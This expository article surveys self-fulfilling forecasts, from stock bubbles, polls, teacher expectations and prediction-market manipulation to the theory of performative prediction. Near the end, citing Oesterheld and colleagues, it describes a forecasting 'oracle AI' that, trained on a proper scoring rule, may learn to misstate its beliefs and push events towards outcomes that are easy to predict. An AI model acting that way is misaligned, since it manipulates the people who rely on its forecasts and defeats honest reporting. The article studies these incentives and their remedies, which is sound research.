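Fama defines a bubble as an irrational strong rise in prices "that implies a predictable strong decline", and says that nobody has found a reliable way to predict the decline. Greenwood, Shleifer and You (2018) tested this claim in *Bubbles for Fama*. They found 40 cases between 1928 and 2012 in which an American industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the whole market by 100 percentage points. They counted a case as a crash if the shares fell by 40 per cent or more at any point in the next two years.

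| Rise over two years | Cases | Share that crashed | Average return over the next two years, compared with the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 168 | 20% | +3% |
| 100% or more | 40 | 53% | 0% |
| 150% or more | 15 | 80% | −10% |

Of the 40 industries whose share prices doubled, 21 crashed within two years. An industry picked at random has a 14 per cent chance of a crash in that time, so a steep rise is a warning. Yet Fama was right about average returns after a doubling. The 21 industries that crashed lost an average of 42 per cent over two years and the other 19 gained an average of 46 per cent, so the overall average return was about zero. Betting against these industries would have lost a lot of money at first even in the cases that did crash, because on average prices rose by another 30 per cent and peaked six months after the doubling.

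After a steep rise, a crash was more likely if prices had become more volatile or had risen faster towards the end, if companies were issuing many new shares, or if newer companies had gained most. These signs also helped to predict returns. The same rule gave similar results in 31 other countries, where 53 of 107 steep rises ended in a crash. Using company accounts from 49 countries, Arif and Sul (2023) found that industries were more likely to crash if they had added most to their operating assets during a run-up. This fits Soros's claim that a wrong price changes the facts, because companies that can raise money cheaply build too much.

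Goetzmann, Manninen and Tyler (2026), in *Bubbles, Booms and Crashes in the US Stock Market 1792-2024*, repeated the test with data up to 2024 and with older records from 1871 to 1938. They again found that prices were flat on average after a boom and that crashes became more common. But when they measured industries relative to the market, further booms also became more common. This suggests that a steep rise mainly predicts large price moves in either direction. Greenwood and colleagues had not found that another boom became more likely, but the two studies define booms differently, so the question remains open.

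The rule would have been little help in forecasting the 2008 crash. In October 2003 it flagged construction companies, which include house builders, but their shares rose by another 68 per cent over the next two years. It never flagged banks, because their shares had never doubled relative to the market. It flagged coal companies in June 2008, just before they lost most of their value.

Debt seems to be a better guide than share prices to this kind of crisis. In a 2022 study of 42 countries since 1950, Greenwood, Shleifer and two colleagues found that when debt and asset prices had both grown fast for three years, a financial crisis began within the next three years about 40 per cent of the time, compared with about 7 per cent in normal times. The researchers already knew which countries had suffered crises when they chose the measure, so the 40 per cent figure may overstate the risk in future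 booms. Even so, it is a much stronger warning than most policymakers thought possible in 2005. The finding also supports the main idea in Soros's account, that credit and prices are most dangerous when they rise together.

House buyers in 2006 could also see how large each area's boom had been, which turned out to be a fair guide to where prices would fall furthest. A careful forecaster could have said that a bust, if one came, would be worst in places such as Las Vegas and Phoenix, but could not have said when it would start.

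If lenders had believed such a forecast early, they would have brought the fall forward and made it smaller. In the example town, suppose lenders become alarmed after year 1 and immediately cut their loans to 70 per cent. The price drops from $220,000 to $194,000 and then to $175,800. Buyers from year 1 then owe about $4,000 more than their houses are worth, compared with $22,000 for year-3 buyers in the original version. The warning would have come true, and people would probably have blamed the forecaster for the fall.

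## How far polls, rankings and official forecasts move their own outcomes

To measure the effect of a public forecast, a researcher would have to compare what happened after publication with what would have happened if the forecast had stayed private, which nobody can observe. Similarly, nobody can say how house prices would have moved if lenders had believed a warning in 2003. Comparing elections that had polls with elections that had none is a poor substitute, because newspapers tend to poll races that are already close.

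Random assignment avoids this problem. If a coin decides which voters see a poll, the two groups otherwise differ only by chance, so the voters who did not see it show roughly what the others would have done without it. Medical researchers use the same idea to separate the effect of a drug from the effect of expecting one. Biggs describes trials in which patients on a drip all receive a painkiller, but only some of them know it. The extra relief in the informed group comes from belief, and its size depends on how firmly patients believe. In ordinary trials, where patients know they may be getting a placebo, the placebo reduced pain by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with no treatment. When researchers told patients that the placebo was an effective painkiller, the reduction was 0.85 standard deviations.

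### Teachers' expectations

In the 1960s the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school principal Lenore Jacobson gave the pupils of a Californian elementary school an intelligence test. They told the teachers that it could identify children about to "bloom". They then named about a fifth of the pupils, whom they had picked at random. Eight months later the named children had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, and the others 8.4.

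Almost all of the 3.8-point gap came from the two youngest grades, where the gaps were about 15 and 10 points. Scores in those grades were also the least reliable. The psychologist Robert Thorndike pointed out that one first-grade class had an average reasoning score of 31, which would mean the whole class was severely disabled. The test evidently did not suit children that young.

Stephen Raudenbush pooled the later experiments in 1984 and found that the gain of about a third of a standard deviation almost disappeared when teachers had already known their pupils for more than two weeks. Teachers who have marked a child's work have little reason to believe an outsider's prediction about that child.

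In 2005, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed 35 years of research on teachers' expectations and concluded that these expectations are self-fulfilling, but that the effects are typically small. An expectation one standard deviation too high raises a pupil's results by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and the gain tends to fade in later years.

Some groups respond much more to expectations. In the Michigan data that Biggs cites, moving from a teacher's lowest expectation to her highest predicted a rise from a C to a B+ for Black pupils. That figure comes from statistical adjustment, not an experiment, and it compares two extremes. In experiments in the Israeli army, trainees whose instructors had been misled into expecting more of them finished 0.86 standard deviations ahead of other trainees. Army instructors don't know their trainees beforehand and control most of their day, which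 may explain the larger effect.

### False hits

The sociologists Matthew Salganik and Duncan Watts, working with Peter Dodds, built a website where visitors could play 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The others entered one of eight copies of the market, which ran separately and showed how often earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song. One song that ranked 26th among visitors who saw no download counts finished first in one copy and 40th in another.

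In a second experiment, with about 12,000 visitors, Salganik and Watts showed visitors false forecasts of popularity. They let the download counts build up without interference, then reversed their order in two copies of the site, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. A third copy kept the true counts.

Most songs became somewhat more or less popular, in line with their false counts, but the very best songs slowly climbed back up the rankings. Total downloads were about a quarter lower in the two markets with false counts than in the one with true counts. Visitors tended to start with the songs at the top of the list, which were the ones earlier visitors had liked least, and could leave without downloading anything if they disliked them. So false rankings changed which songs people tried, but did much less to make them like a bad song.

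### Voting with the winner

Herbert Simon's election example assumed that a poll could lower a trailing candidate's share by 0.4 of a point for every point she was behind. Measured effects are mostly smaller, and they depend on how the poll is presented. In *Off the Fence, Onto the Bandwagon?* (2016), Van der Meer, Hakhverdian and Aaldering gave 23,421 Dutch voters results from real polls. The plain figures had no effect on how people intended to vote, but a text stressing that a party was gaining raised its support.

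A survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls?* also found that voters moved towards a party that was gaining, but found no shift towards one that was losing. In 2008 the political scientist Sibylle Hardmeier pooled earlier studies and found a small average shift towards the leader.

Farjam (2021), in *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations*, had participants vote on how to divide $1,200 between political groups, so that their choices had consequences that survey answers lack. Showing them polls raised votes for the most popular option by an average of 7 per cent. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are Public Opinion Polls Self-Fulfilling Prophecies?*, found that polls on three policies also shifted people's own views, by amounts that varied with the policy.

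French elections provide a test with real votes. In local and parliamentary contests, several candidates can qualify for a second round a week after the first. Vincent Pons, Clémence Tricaud and a colleague compared candidates who had finished almost level in the first round, which isolates the effect of rank, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. Candidates who had narrowly come first were 5.8 percentage points more likely to win the seat than those who had narrowly come second, partly because lower-ranked candidates withdrew more often. A first-round result is also more reliable information than a poll, so a published poll probably has a smaller effect.

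### Staying at home

A forecast can also affect who votes. Since about 2008, news sites have often converted polls into a chance of winning, so a small lead in votes can appear as a high chance of winning. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a forecast of an invented Senate race. Participants who read that their preferred candidate would get 55 per cent of the vote expected her, on average, to get 56.5 per cent. Those who read the same forecast expressed as an 87 per cent chance of winning expected her to win in a landslide, with 64.6 per cent of the vote.

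Westwood and colleagues tested whether forecasts change voting in a game with 1,171 people. Each player belonged to one of two teams, won or lost $2 with the team, and could pay $1 to cast a vote for it. The researchers randomly chose the forecasts of each team's chance of winning and vote share. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when a team's chance of winning was 20 points from even odds, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points from even odds. Changes in the forecast vote share had no detectable effect.

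The statistician Nate Silver, who publishes such forecasts, objected that the survey showed people to be underconfident. On one question it did, as people shown an 87 per cent chance put it at only 70 per cent. But they also expected a landslide, and either belief could influence whether they voted. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, agreed that probabilities mislead readers but was unsure that they could swing an election. He was discussing a rival study by Oleg Urminsky and Lucy Shen, which had found no significant effect on voting intentions among 854 people. Intentions are a weak test, because 93 per cent of people in Westwood's survey said they would vote whatever they had read.

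Lower turnout can change the winner only if it reduces one side's vote more than the other's. Suppose 2,000,000 people would vote for A and 1,980,000 for B if nobody published a forecast. A forecast of a comfortable win for A then keeps 2 per cent of A's voters and 0.5 per cent of B's at home. B wins by 1,970,100 to 1,960,000, so publishing the forecast has made it wrong. In the game, however, voting fell about equally for teams that were ahead and teams that were behind. Westwood and colleagues suggest that forecasts hurt Hillary Clinton in 2016 because Democrats saw more of them. This is possible, but the game could not test it.

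Field experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people are more likely to vote when they think an election is close. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed voters polls that made a real race look either close or one-sided. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but not their likelihood of voting. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) did find an effect in seven states, using phone calls that described a type of contest as decided by few votes or by many.

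The largest estimate comes from French overseas territories that used to vote after the mainland's exit polls were out. Westwood and colleagues cite a study that compared turnout before and after a reform ended this practice, and found that the early results had reduced turnout by 12 percentage points. Exit polls leave much less doubt about the winner than a poll taken a week earlier, so this estimate may be consistent with findings that earlier polls had no effect.

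### Odds that people can trade

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents amounts to a public forecast of about 60 per cent. Monthly trading on two such markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, rose from under $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. These forecasts carry two extra risks, because someone may push the price to mislead people who rely on it or change the event to win the bet.

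Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested manipulation on 817 markets run by the site Manifold. They randomly raised each price by 5 points, lowered it by 5, or left it alone. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets was still 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders had apparently taken the false price as information. Busy markets were harder to distort, and so were those whose question also had a public forecast elsewhere. The markets averaged just 27 traders and used a currency that could be spent only on charity. A follow-up with currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results.

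A distortion in the betting price would have to be large to affect voters much. In Westwood's game, moving the odds 5 points further from even reduced voting by less than 1 point. Other markets may react faster than voters. On election night in 2018, an error in Silver's live model briefly gave the Republicans a 60 per cent chance of winning the House. Their price on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50 cents, and yields on US government bonds rose by a few hundredths of a percentage point.

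Evidence of the second risk comes from a Polymarket contract on whether Bitcoin's price would be higher at the end of a five-minute window than at its start. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that after the contract's launch in February 2026, net buying or selling of Bitcoin on the exchange Binance jumped by about 50 per cent in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the resulting price change reversed within another ten seconds, as one would expect if traders were pushing the price to win their bets. A side with a chance of 90 per cent or more just before the close lost 1 per cent of the time in normal windows, but 34 per cent of the time when unusually heavy late trading went against it.

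Real news arriving late would also overturn some near-certain bets, so the 34 per cent figure is not proof on its own. A change of rules gives better evidence. In August 2026 Polymarket began to settle the contract on Bitcoin's average price over the last 60 seconds, which made a ten-second push about a sixth as effective. Late pushes then stopped deciding outcomes. The accounts that had gained $7.4 million in suspicious windows over the previous 79 days made $8,000 in the next 79. (Some of that fall was bound to happen, because the researchers had picked those accounts for their earlier profits.)

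In the Bitcoin case, traders pushed the price to profit from the contract, and nobody had to believe the forecast. This route therefore skips the second of the four steps, and publishing more accurate odds would not stop traders from using it.

Elections are much harder to move than a five-minute price, but people still have an incentive to try. Levy (2026), in *2026's elections could test how heavy trading on prediction markets affects races*, reports that Kalshi fined a congressional candidate in North Carolina and suspended her for three years for trading on her own race. The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) describes a worry that voters will trust the odds too much and allege fraud when the result differs. These effects are feared but have not been measured. However, in a laboratory experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found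 that merely suspecting manipulation led managers to ignore useful prices and make worse decisions.

### Deaths that did not happen

On 16 March 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVID-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody reacted to it. The British government ordered a lockdown a week later. By the end of August, the United Kingdom had recorded about 41,000 deaths and the United States about 180,000. These lower numbers neither confirm nor refute the model, because people did react.

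Estimates of what would have happened without a response depend on a model. Another Imperial team calculated that government measures had prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early May 2020. The team attributed almost all of the fall in infections to those measures, including any part that came from people choosing to stay at home.

That part may have been large. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records to track visits to American businesses, comparing nearby places under different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions accounted for only 7. People were mostly acting on what they had learned about the danger. But they had learned it from death counts, friends and pictures of Italian hospitals as well as from forecasts, and the study cannot separate the effects of these sources.

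A randomised experiment suggests that a more frightening forecast does not always make people more careful. In 2020 Jesper Akesson and colleagues gave 3,610 people in Britain and the United States either a high or a low expert estimate of how infectious the Covid-19 virus was, or no estimate. People who believed the virus was more infectious said they were less willing to keep their distance from others, perhaps because they thought they would catch it anyway. The study did not measure behaviour, but if people act the same way in practice, a forecast can fail to prevent a disaster because it makes the disaster look inevitable.

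### Growth and inflation

The economists Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart gave Americans one of two real predictions by professional forecasters, which put the chance of a recession at either 35 or 5 per cent. People who saw the higher figure became more pessimistic about the economy and their own prospects, and planned to spend less. If enough people cut their spending, the forecast would help to bring about the recession.

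A forecast of higher inflation can push inflation up through firms and down through households. In experiments by Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and colleagues, Italian firms with higher inflation expectations raised their prices, but they also cut jobs and investment. Dutch households that came to expect higher inflation bought fewer durable goods, such as cars, apparently because they expected to be poorer. Under the usual theory, they would have bought sooner, which would have raised prices and made the forecast self-fulfilling.

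Most people never see these forecasts. In another of the group's experiments, with nearly 20,000 American households, reading a Federal Reserve statement changed inflation expectations about as much as being told the Fed's inflation target. Reading a newspaper account of the Fed's meeting had about half the effect. The changes had largely faded within six months.

Evidence about whole economies comes from the growth forecasts that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes for its member countries. Paul Beaudry and Tim Willems noticed that some of the officials who lead the IMF's work on a country are habitually more optimistic than others. The IMF moves these officials between countries, so a country may get an overly optimistic forecast because of who is in charge. Beaudry and Willems found that these forecasts were self-defeating, because countries that received them borrowed more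 and were more likely to suffer recessions and debt problems a few years later. The method relies on the IMF not sending its optimists to countries that are already heading for trouble.

### Where the four steps fail

The cases differ mainly in which step is weakest.

| Forecast | Known? | Believed? | Acted on? | Enough to move the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Widely | Mostly | By few voters | Only in close races |
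| List of promising pupils | By the teacher | Only if she does not yet know them | Yes | Modestly |
| Song's download count | By every visitor | Yes | Yes | Yes, except for the best songs |
| Deaths in an epidemic | Widely | Often | Yes | Probably, by an unknown amount |
| Inflation | By few people | When researchers supply it | Somewhat | Unclear |
| IMF growth forecast | By governments and lenders | Apparently | Yes, by borrowing | Over several years |

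An experiment that gives people a forecast can overstate its effect, because outside the experiment many people may never see the forecast. Suppose a recession forecast reaches 20 per cent of households, half of those believe it, and the believers cut their spending by 2 per cent. Total spending falls by 0.2 per cent, but a researcher who gives the forecast to everyone in her sample will measure a fall of 1 per cent.

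The same experiment can also miss part of the effect. When households spend less, shops lay off staff, who then spend less too. This hurts both the households that saw the forecast and those that did not, so comparing the two groups does not measure it. To include such chain reactions, researchers have to randomise whole systems, as Salganik and Watts did with copies of their music market and Rasooly and Rozzi did with prediction markets. Researchers cannot copy a national economy, which is why the IMF's changes of staff are useful.

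## Methods for forecasting when the forecast has an effect

A forecaster who knows that people react to forecasts still has to decide which number to publish. The proofs of 1954 showed that there is usually a number that will come true after it is published, but finding it required knowing exactly how the outcome responds to the forecast. Computer scientists have since developed methods that require much less knowledge, mostly by publishing a forecast, observing the outcome and adjusting.

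Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) founded and named the field of performative prediction. They study predictive models, which are rules that turn facts about a person, such as income and past debts, into a forecast, such as the chance of defaulting on a loan. Machine learning researchers normally assume that the data stay the same whichever model people use. Perdomo and colleagues replaced that assumption with a distribution map, which gives the data a bank would observe after adopting each possible model. It works like the response function R, but describes a whole population instead of a single number. A model's performative risk is its average error on the data that result from its use.

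### Retraining

When a model becomes inaccurate, its owner usually retrains it, which means fitting it again to the latest data. Suppose that

outcome = 10 + 0.5 × forecast.

Suppose an outcome would be 10 without a forecast, and publishing a forecast adds half the forecast's value to it. A forecaster who ignores this effect publishes 10, and the outcome is 15. If each new forecast repeats the last outcome, the next three are 15, 17.5 and 18.75. Each round halves the distance to 20, the fixed point, where the forecast equals the outcome.

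If the effect is 1.2 instead of 0.5, the forecasts are 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and the error grows with each correction. If the effect is below −1, the forecasts alternate between too high and too low, as the bridge forecasts did when drivers were easily scared.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this rule. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most that the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, β is how fast the slope of the error measure changes when the data change, and γ is how sharply the error measure curves upwards around its lowest point. For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is that ε is below 1, as in the example. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. With a factor of 0.9, the same reduction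 takes 66 rounds, or more than 16 years for a forecaster who publishes every quarter, and people would have to keep responding in the same way throughout.

### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model has the smallest error of any model on the data that results from publishing it, so retraining on that data gives the same model. An optimal model has the lowest performative risk of all the models the forecaster could have published. The two can differ, as in this example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues. A lender sorts risky borrowers into two equal groups. Without forecasts, 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other would default. But the lender charges more interest when it forecasts more defaults, so a group's default rate rises by 1 point for every 4 points its forecast is above 50 per cent, and falls by 1 point for every 4 points its forecast is below 50 per cent.

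| Forecasts for the two groups | Actual default rates | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% (ignoring the effect) | 62.5% and 37.5% | 0.235 |
| 63.3% and 36.7% (stable) | 63.3% and 36.7% | 0.232 |
| 70% and 30% (optimal) | 65% and 35% | 0.230 |

The optimal forecasts are wrong by 5 points but still have the lowest average error, because they push the two groups further apart and so make each borrower's result easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish two ways to predict well: learning, which means fitting the world as it is, and steering, which means moving the world to where it is easier to predict.

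A forecaster can check that a model is stable by seeing whether another model would have better fitted the data it produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because those data never contradict the model even if publishing a different one would have worked better. Checking that a model is optimal is harder, because the forecaster has to know how every alternative would have done on the data that it would have caused, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. They sort methods by how much the forecaster knows about the distribution map. Forecasters who can accurately simulate people's responses can test models on a computer, while everyone else has to publish them to see how they do.

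### When no single forecast is right

Retraining can also fail when people's response to a forecast changes abruptly at some value. Schools in Wisconsin use a model to predict which pupils will graduate, and the chance of graduating jumps at the cut-off below which schools offer extra help. Such a jump can make a correct forecast impossible. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a government orders people to keep their distance whenever the forecast chance of a wave of infections is above 50 per cent, that distancing always prevents the wave, and that the wave always comes without it. A wave then comes whenever the forecast is 50 per cent or lower, and never when it is higher, so retraining alternates forever between forecasts of 100 and 0 per cent. Even when the response has no jumps, nobody knows a fast general method for finding a single stable model once the effect is well above the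 threshold of 1.

Randomising solves this problem, as it did for Holmes and Moriarty. The forecaster uses a "no-regret" learning method, whose average error ends up about as low as the best single model's on the same data. They publish each model the method produces in turn, then keep choosing among them at random. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) proved that this mixture is close to stable however people respond.

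The number of models a forecaster must publish can still be a serious obstacle. A social media company may collect hundreds of thousands of observations a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In a second paper, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo reduced the number of releases to roughly the number of model parameters times the logarithm of the required accuracy. Making the result a thousand times more accurate then adds about seven releases per parameter, ignoring constant factors, whereas the earlier method multiplied the number of releases by a power of a thousand. If the response is weak enough to meet the threshold condition, the forecaster can also average the models into one stable model and stop randomising.

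### Calibrated and useless

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returns to Morgenstern's question of whether public forecasts can be accurate. Perdomo's standard is calibration, which means that events given a probability of 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time. He proved that a forecaster can find calibrated forecasts efficiently, without assuming that outcomes respond smoothly to the forecast. He also proved that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so four times as many observations halve it.

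One method that achieves this is to choose each new forecast so that the errors on similar earlier forecasts cancel. If forecasts near 30 per cent have turned out too low and those near 40 per cent too high, the next forecast falls between the two. This keeps errors in one direction from accumulating, however people respond to the forecasts. After enough rounds, the forecaster handles each new case by picking a past round at random and applying the rule used in that round.

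The theorem covers forecasts that change what happens to people, but not cases where people change the facts about themselves that go into the forecast, for example by opening new credit accounts to look like better borrowers. It also requires the forecaster to publish many forecasts to people whose way of responding stays the same.

Perdomo warns that calibrated forecasts can be worthless. In his example, people do almost exactly what the forecast says. The real chance is 1 point higher than the published chance if the published chance is 50 per cent or less, and 1 point lower if it is more than 50, so no published number is exactly right. But a forecaster who publishes 50 per cent half the time and just above 50 the other half will see the event happen 51 and 49 per cent of the time respectively, or about 50 per cent overall. These forecasts are calibrated, yet they explain none of the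 variation in what happens, and their average squared error is 0.25. A forecaster who always published 0 per cent would be out by 1 point and have an average squared error of 0.01.

The example is extreme, because few forecasts have such power over events, but it shows that calibration alone is not a sufficient goal. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster should use the power to steer events, while other researchers see that power as a danger.

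### How accuracy scores reward steering

People who pay or rank forecasters often use a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who cannot affect the event does best by reporting an honest belief. Squared error is one such rule. If the published probability is p and the real probability is q, the expected cost is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first part measures how unpredictable the event is, and the second how wrong the forecast is. If q is fixed, the forecaster can reduce only the second part, and so does best by reporting honestly. If publication changes q, the forecaster can also gain by making the event more predictable.

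Suppose an honest forecast of 50 per cent leaves the event 50 per cent likely. Its expected squared error is 0.25. If publishing 90 per cent instead makes the event 85 per cent likely, the expected squared error is 0.13, of which 0.1275 comes from the uncertainty of the outcome and 0.0025 from the forecast being off by 5 points. The second forecast has about half the expected squared error of the first, even though it is less accurate about the probability and has changed how likely the event is.

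Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw, and the chance of a run becomes

p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

| Published chance of a run | Real chance after publication | Expected cost |
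|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

In the bank example, three forecasts of the chance of a run come true once published: 10, 60 and 90 per cent. The forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent earn the same score, although the bank is far safer under the first, and the newspaper scores best by announcing that a run is certain. Repeatedly correcting the forecast to match the results, known as retraining, removes that incentive, but the outcome then depends on the first forecast. A newspaper that starts at 59 per cent ends at 10, and one that starts at 61 ends at 90.

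Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with only one fixed point, and a fairly weak influence of the forecast on the outcome, in which a dishonest forecast scores better than the honest one. In their simulations with squared error, the best-scoring forecast was often wrong by more than 5 to 10 per cent. They were partly concerned with "oracle AI", a proposed design in which an advanced system only makes predictions and pursues no goals of its own. If its developers train it to maximise a proper score, it may learn to push events towards whatever is easiest to predict.

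Whether a forecasting system has an incentive to misstate its beliefs depends on how developers train it. *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, by Treutlein and Hudson, analyses training that treats the outcome as given, as when a system learns from old records that its forecasts could not have changed. Such a system can settle only on fixed points, so it has no reason to misstate its beliefs. But developers could accidentally bring the incentive back, for instance by trying many training methods and keeping the one with the best live scores. Treutlein and Hudson also find that a prediction market ends up close to a fixed point if each trader is too small to move the price much. The traders who pushed Bitcoin's price to win their bets got round that limit by trading Bitcoin itself.

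Another approach is to change the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that, for yes-or-no events, rules that punish inaccuracy much more heavily than they reward predictable outcomes can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a fixed point. They proved that this is impossible for events with three or more possible outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation in a model where the user can audit the forecaster.

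*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes a more direct remedy, which is to score only the forecast's distance from the truth. For a yes-or-no event with forecast probability p and true probability q, this is (p − q)². It can be estimated from two independent events that received the same forecast. Each event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not, and the estimate is the product of the two differences between p and these values. The product is very noisy in any one case, but its average is exactly (p − q)². The average penalty is then zero for the honest 50 per cent forecast and 0.0025 for the 90 per cent forecast that steers the outcome. A bank with thousands of similar loans can use this method, but a pollster cannot, because each election happens once.

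A forecast made in good faith can still do harm. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) describe hospital models that predict which patients will die. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient who is predicted to die. The patient then dies, and the hospital records the forecast as a success. Fybish and Susnjak suggest rating each model by how strongly its forecasts influence events and how much damage they could do, then using the rating to decide how closely people should supervise the model.

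### Methods that do not require knowing the response

The simplest precaution is to forecast over a period too short for people to change the result. Boeken and colleagues note that some forecasters published only short-term forecasts during the Covid-19 pandemic for this reason. Most people who will die of an infection in the next two weeks have already caught it, so a frightening forecast today can do little to change the number of deaths in that period. This method needs no special data, but it does not work for share prices, which react within minutes, and it gives a government little time to prepare.

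Forecasters can also seal a forecast by giving a dated copy to someone who opens it after the event. Sealed forecasts provide the private record that Harel's check for self-defeating theories requires, but they can't warn anyone while they stay sealed. A forecaster who also publishes can seal a second number, the outcome expected once people have read the published one. If the published forecast is 90 per cent and the sealed one is 85, the difference shows that the forecaster was trying to influence the outcome.

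Forecasts that are conditional on a policy are more useful to the public. Climate scientists make them when they project temperatures under several emissions scenarios. In the simplified epidemic, no single forecast could be right, but "a wave if people do not keep their distance, and no wave if they do" is right whatever the government decides. Boeken and colleagues proved that this works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the condition. In the epidemic of 2020, a legal order would not have met that requirement as the condition, because most of the fall in visits to American businesses came from people's own choices. A forecaster would have to make the forecast conditional on how much people moved around.

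Another weakness of conditional forecasts is that nobody observes what would have happened under the option not chosen. Suppose an epidemic wave has a 30 per cent chance with distancing and a 99 per cent chance without it. If the forecaster is honest, the government orders distancing and the expected squared error is 0.21. If the forecaster falsely says that distancing makes a wave certain, the government does nothing, the wave almost surely comes, and the expected squared error is about 0.01, while the false claim about distancing is never tested. Boeken and colleagues show that rewarding the forecaster partly for how well the decision turns out can remove this incentive to lie, provided that everyone can agree on what counts as a good result.

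A forecaster who publishes a range can be right without knowing exactly how people will respond. Simon's pollster, whose candidate would win 48 per cent if nobody published a poll, might not know whether the bandwagon effect is 0.2 or 0.4. Publishing 47 per cent would give a result of 47.4 per cent in the first case and 46.8 in the second, so "47, give or take half a point" would be right in both cases, before allowing for sampling error.

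Forecasters usually set the width of a range from their past errors, which can go wrong if nobody was reacting to the forecasts when those errors were made. In the retraining example, suppose that outcomes used to fall within 2 of a private forecast nine times out of ten. A published range of 8 to 12 would nearly always miss, because publication moves the typical outcome to 15. A range of 18 to 22 would work, because it is centred on the fixed point. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the strength of response that decides whether retraining converges also decides whether a forecaster can guarantee that ranges will contain the outcome as often as promised.

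### Measuring the response

The most reliable way to estimate R is to randomise. A lender can add a small random amount to some forecasts, or a traffic service can show its forecast to a random half of its users, and compare the results. This works when the forecast concerns many separate people. A lender needs about 3,800 borrowers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a forecast raises defaults from 10 to 12 per cent. A large bank could collect that many in weeks.

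National forecasters can't run this kind of experiment. Suppose a finance ministry randomly moved its yearly growth forecast up or down by half a point, that half of any change in the forecast passed into actual growth, and that growth varied by about 2 points from year to year for other reasons. The ministry would need roughly 500 years of forecasts to detect the effect with the same reliability, and it would be publishing forecasts it believed were wrong.

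Old forecasts are a cheaper source of evidence, but Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, show that they are often uninformative. Suppose a lender always used the rule

forecast default rate = 30 − 0.5 × income,

with income in thousands of dollars and default rates in per cent, and that the actual default rate was 33 − 0.55 × income. One explanation is that income alone determines defaults. Another is that

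default rate = 18 − 0.3 × income + 0.5 × forecast.

Both explanations fit every past loan exactly, because the forecast never varied independently of income. But they imply different default rates if the lender cuts its forecasts. Borrowers earning $20,000 had a forecast default rate of 20 per cent and an actual rate of 22 per cent. If the lender had forecast 10 per cent instead, the actual rate would still be 22 per cent under the first explanation but 17 per cent under the second.

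Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which past data can separate the effect of a forecast from the effect of the facts it was based on. In the first, the forecasts contained some randomness. In the second, they came in steps, such as "low" and "high" risk, so nearly identical borrowers on either side of a boundary received different forecasts, as pupils did at the Wisconsin cut-off. In the third, the forecasting model was much more complicated than the real relation between the facts and the outcome. All three require a record of the forecast each person received, but many organisations keep only the facts and the outcomes.

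Outside events make it harder to estimate how strongly people respond to a forecast. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) models data that shift partly because of the forecast and partly because of seasons, policies or markets. Suppose the forecaster in the retraining example has settled on 20 and the outcome one year is 22. An outside event may have raised the starting value from 10 to 12, in which case the correct forecast is now 24. Or people may have begun to respond more strongly, by 0.6 instead of 0.5, in which case it is 25. Publishing 20 again would not show which explanation is right. The forecaster would have to publish a different number on purpose, and has little reason to do so if past forecasts have been coming true.
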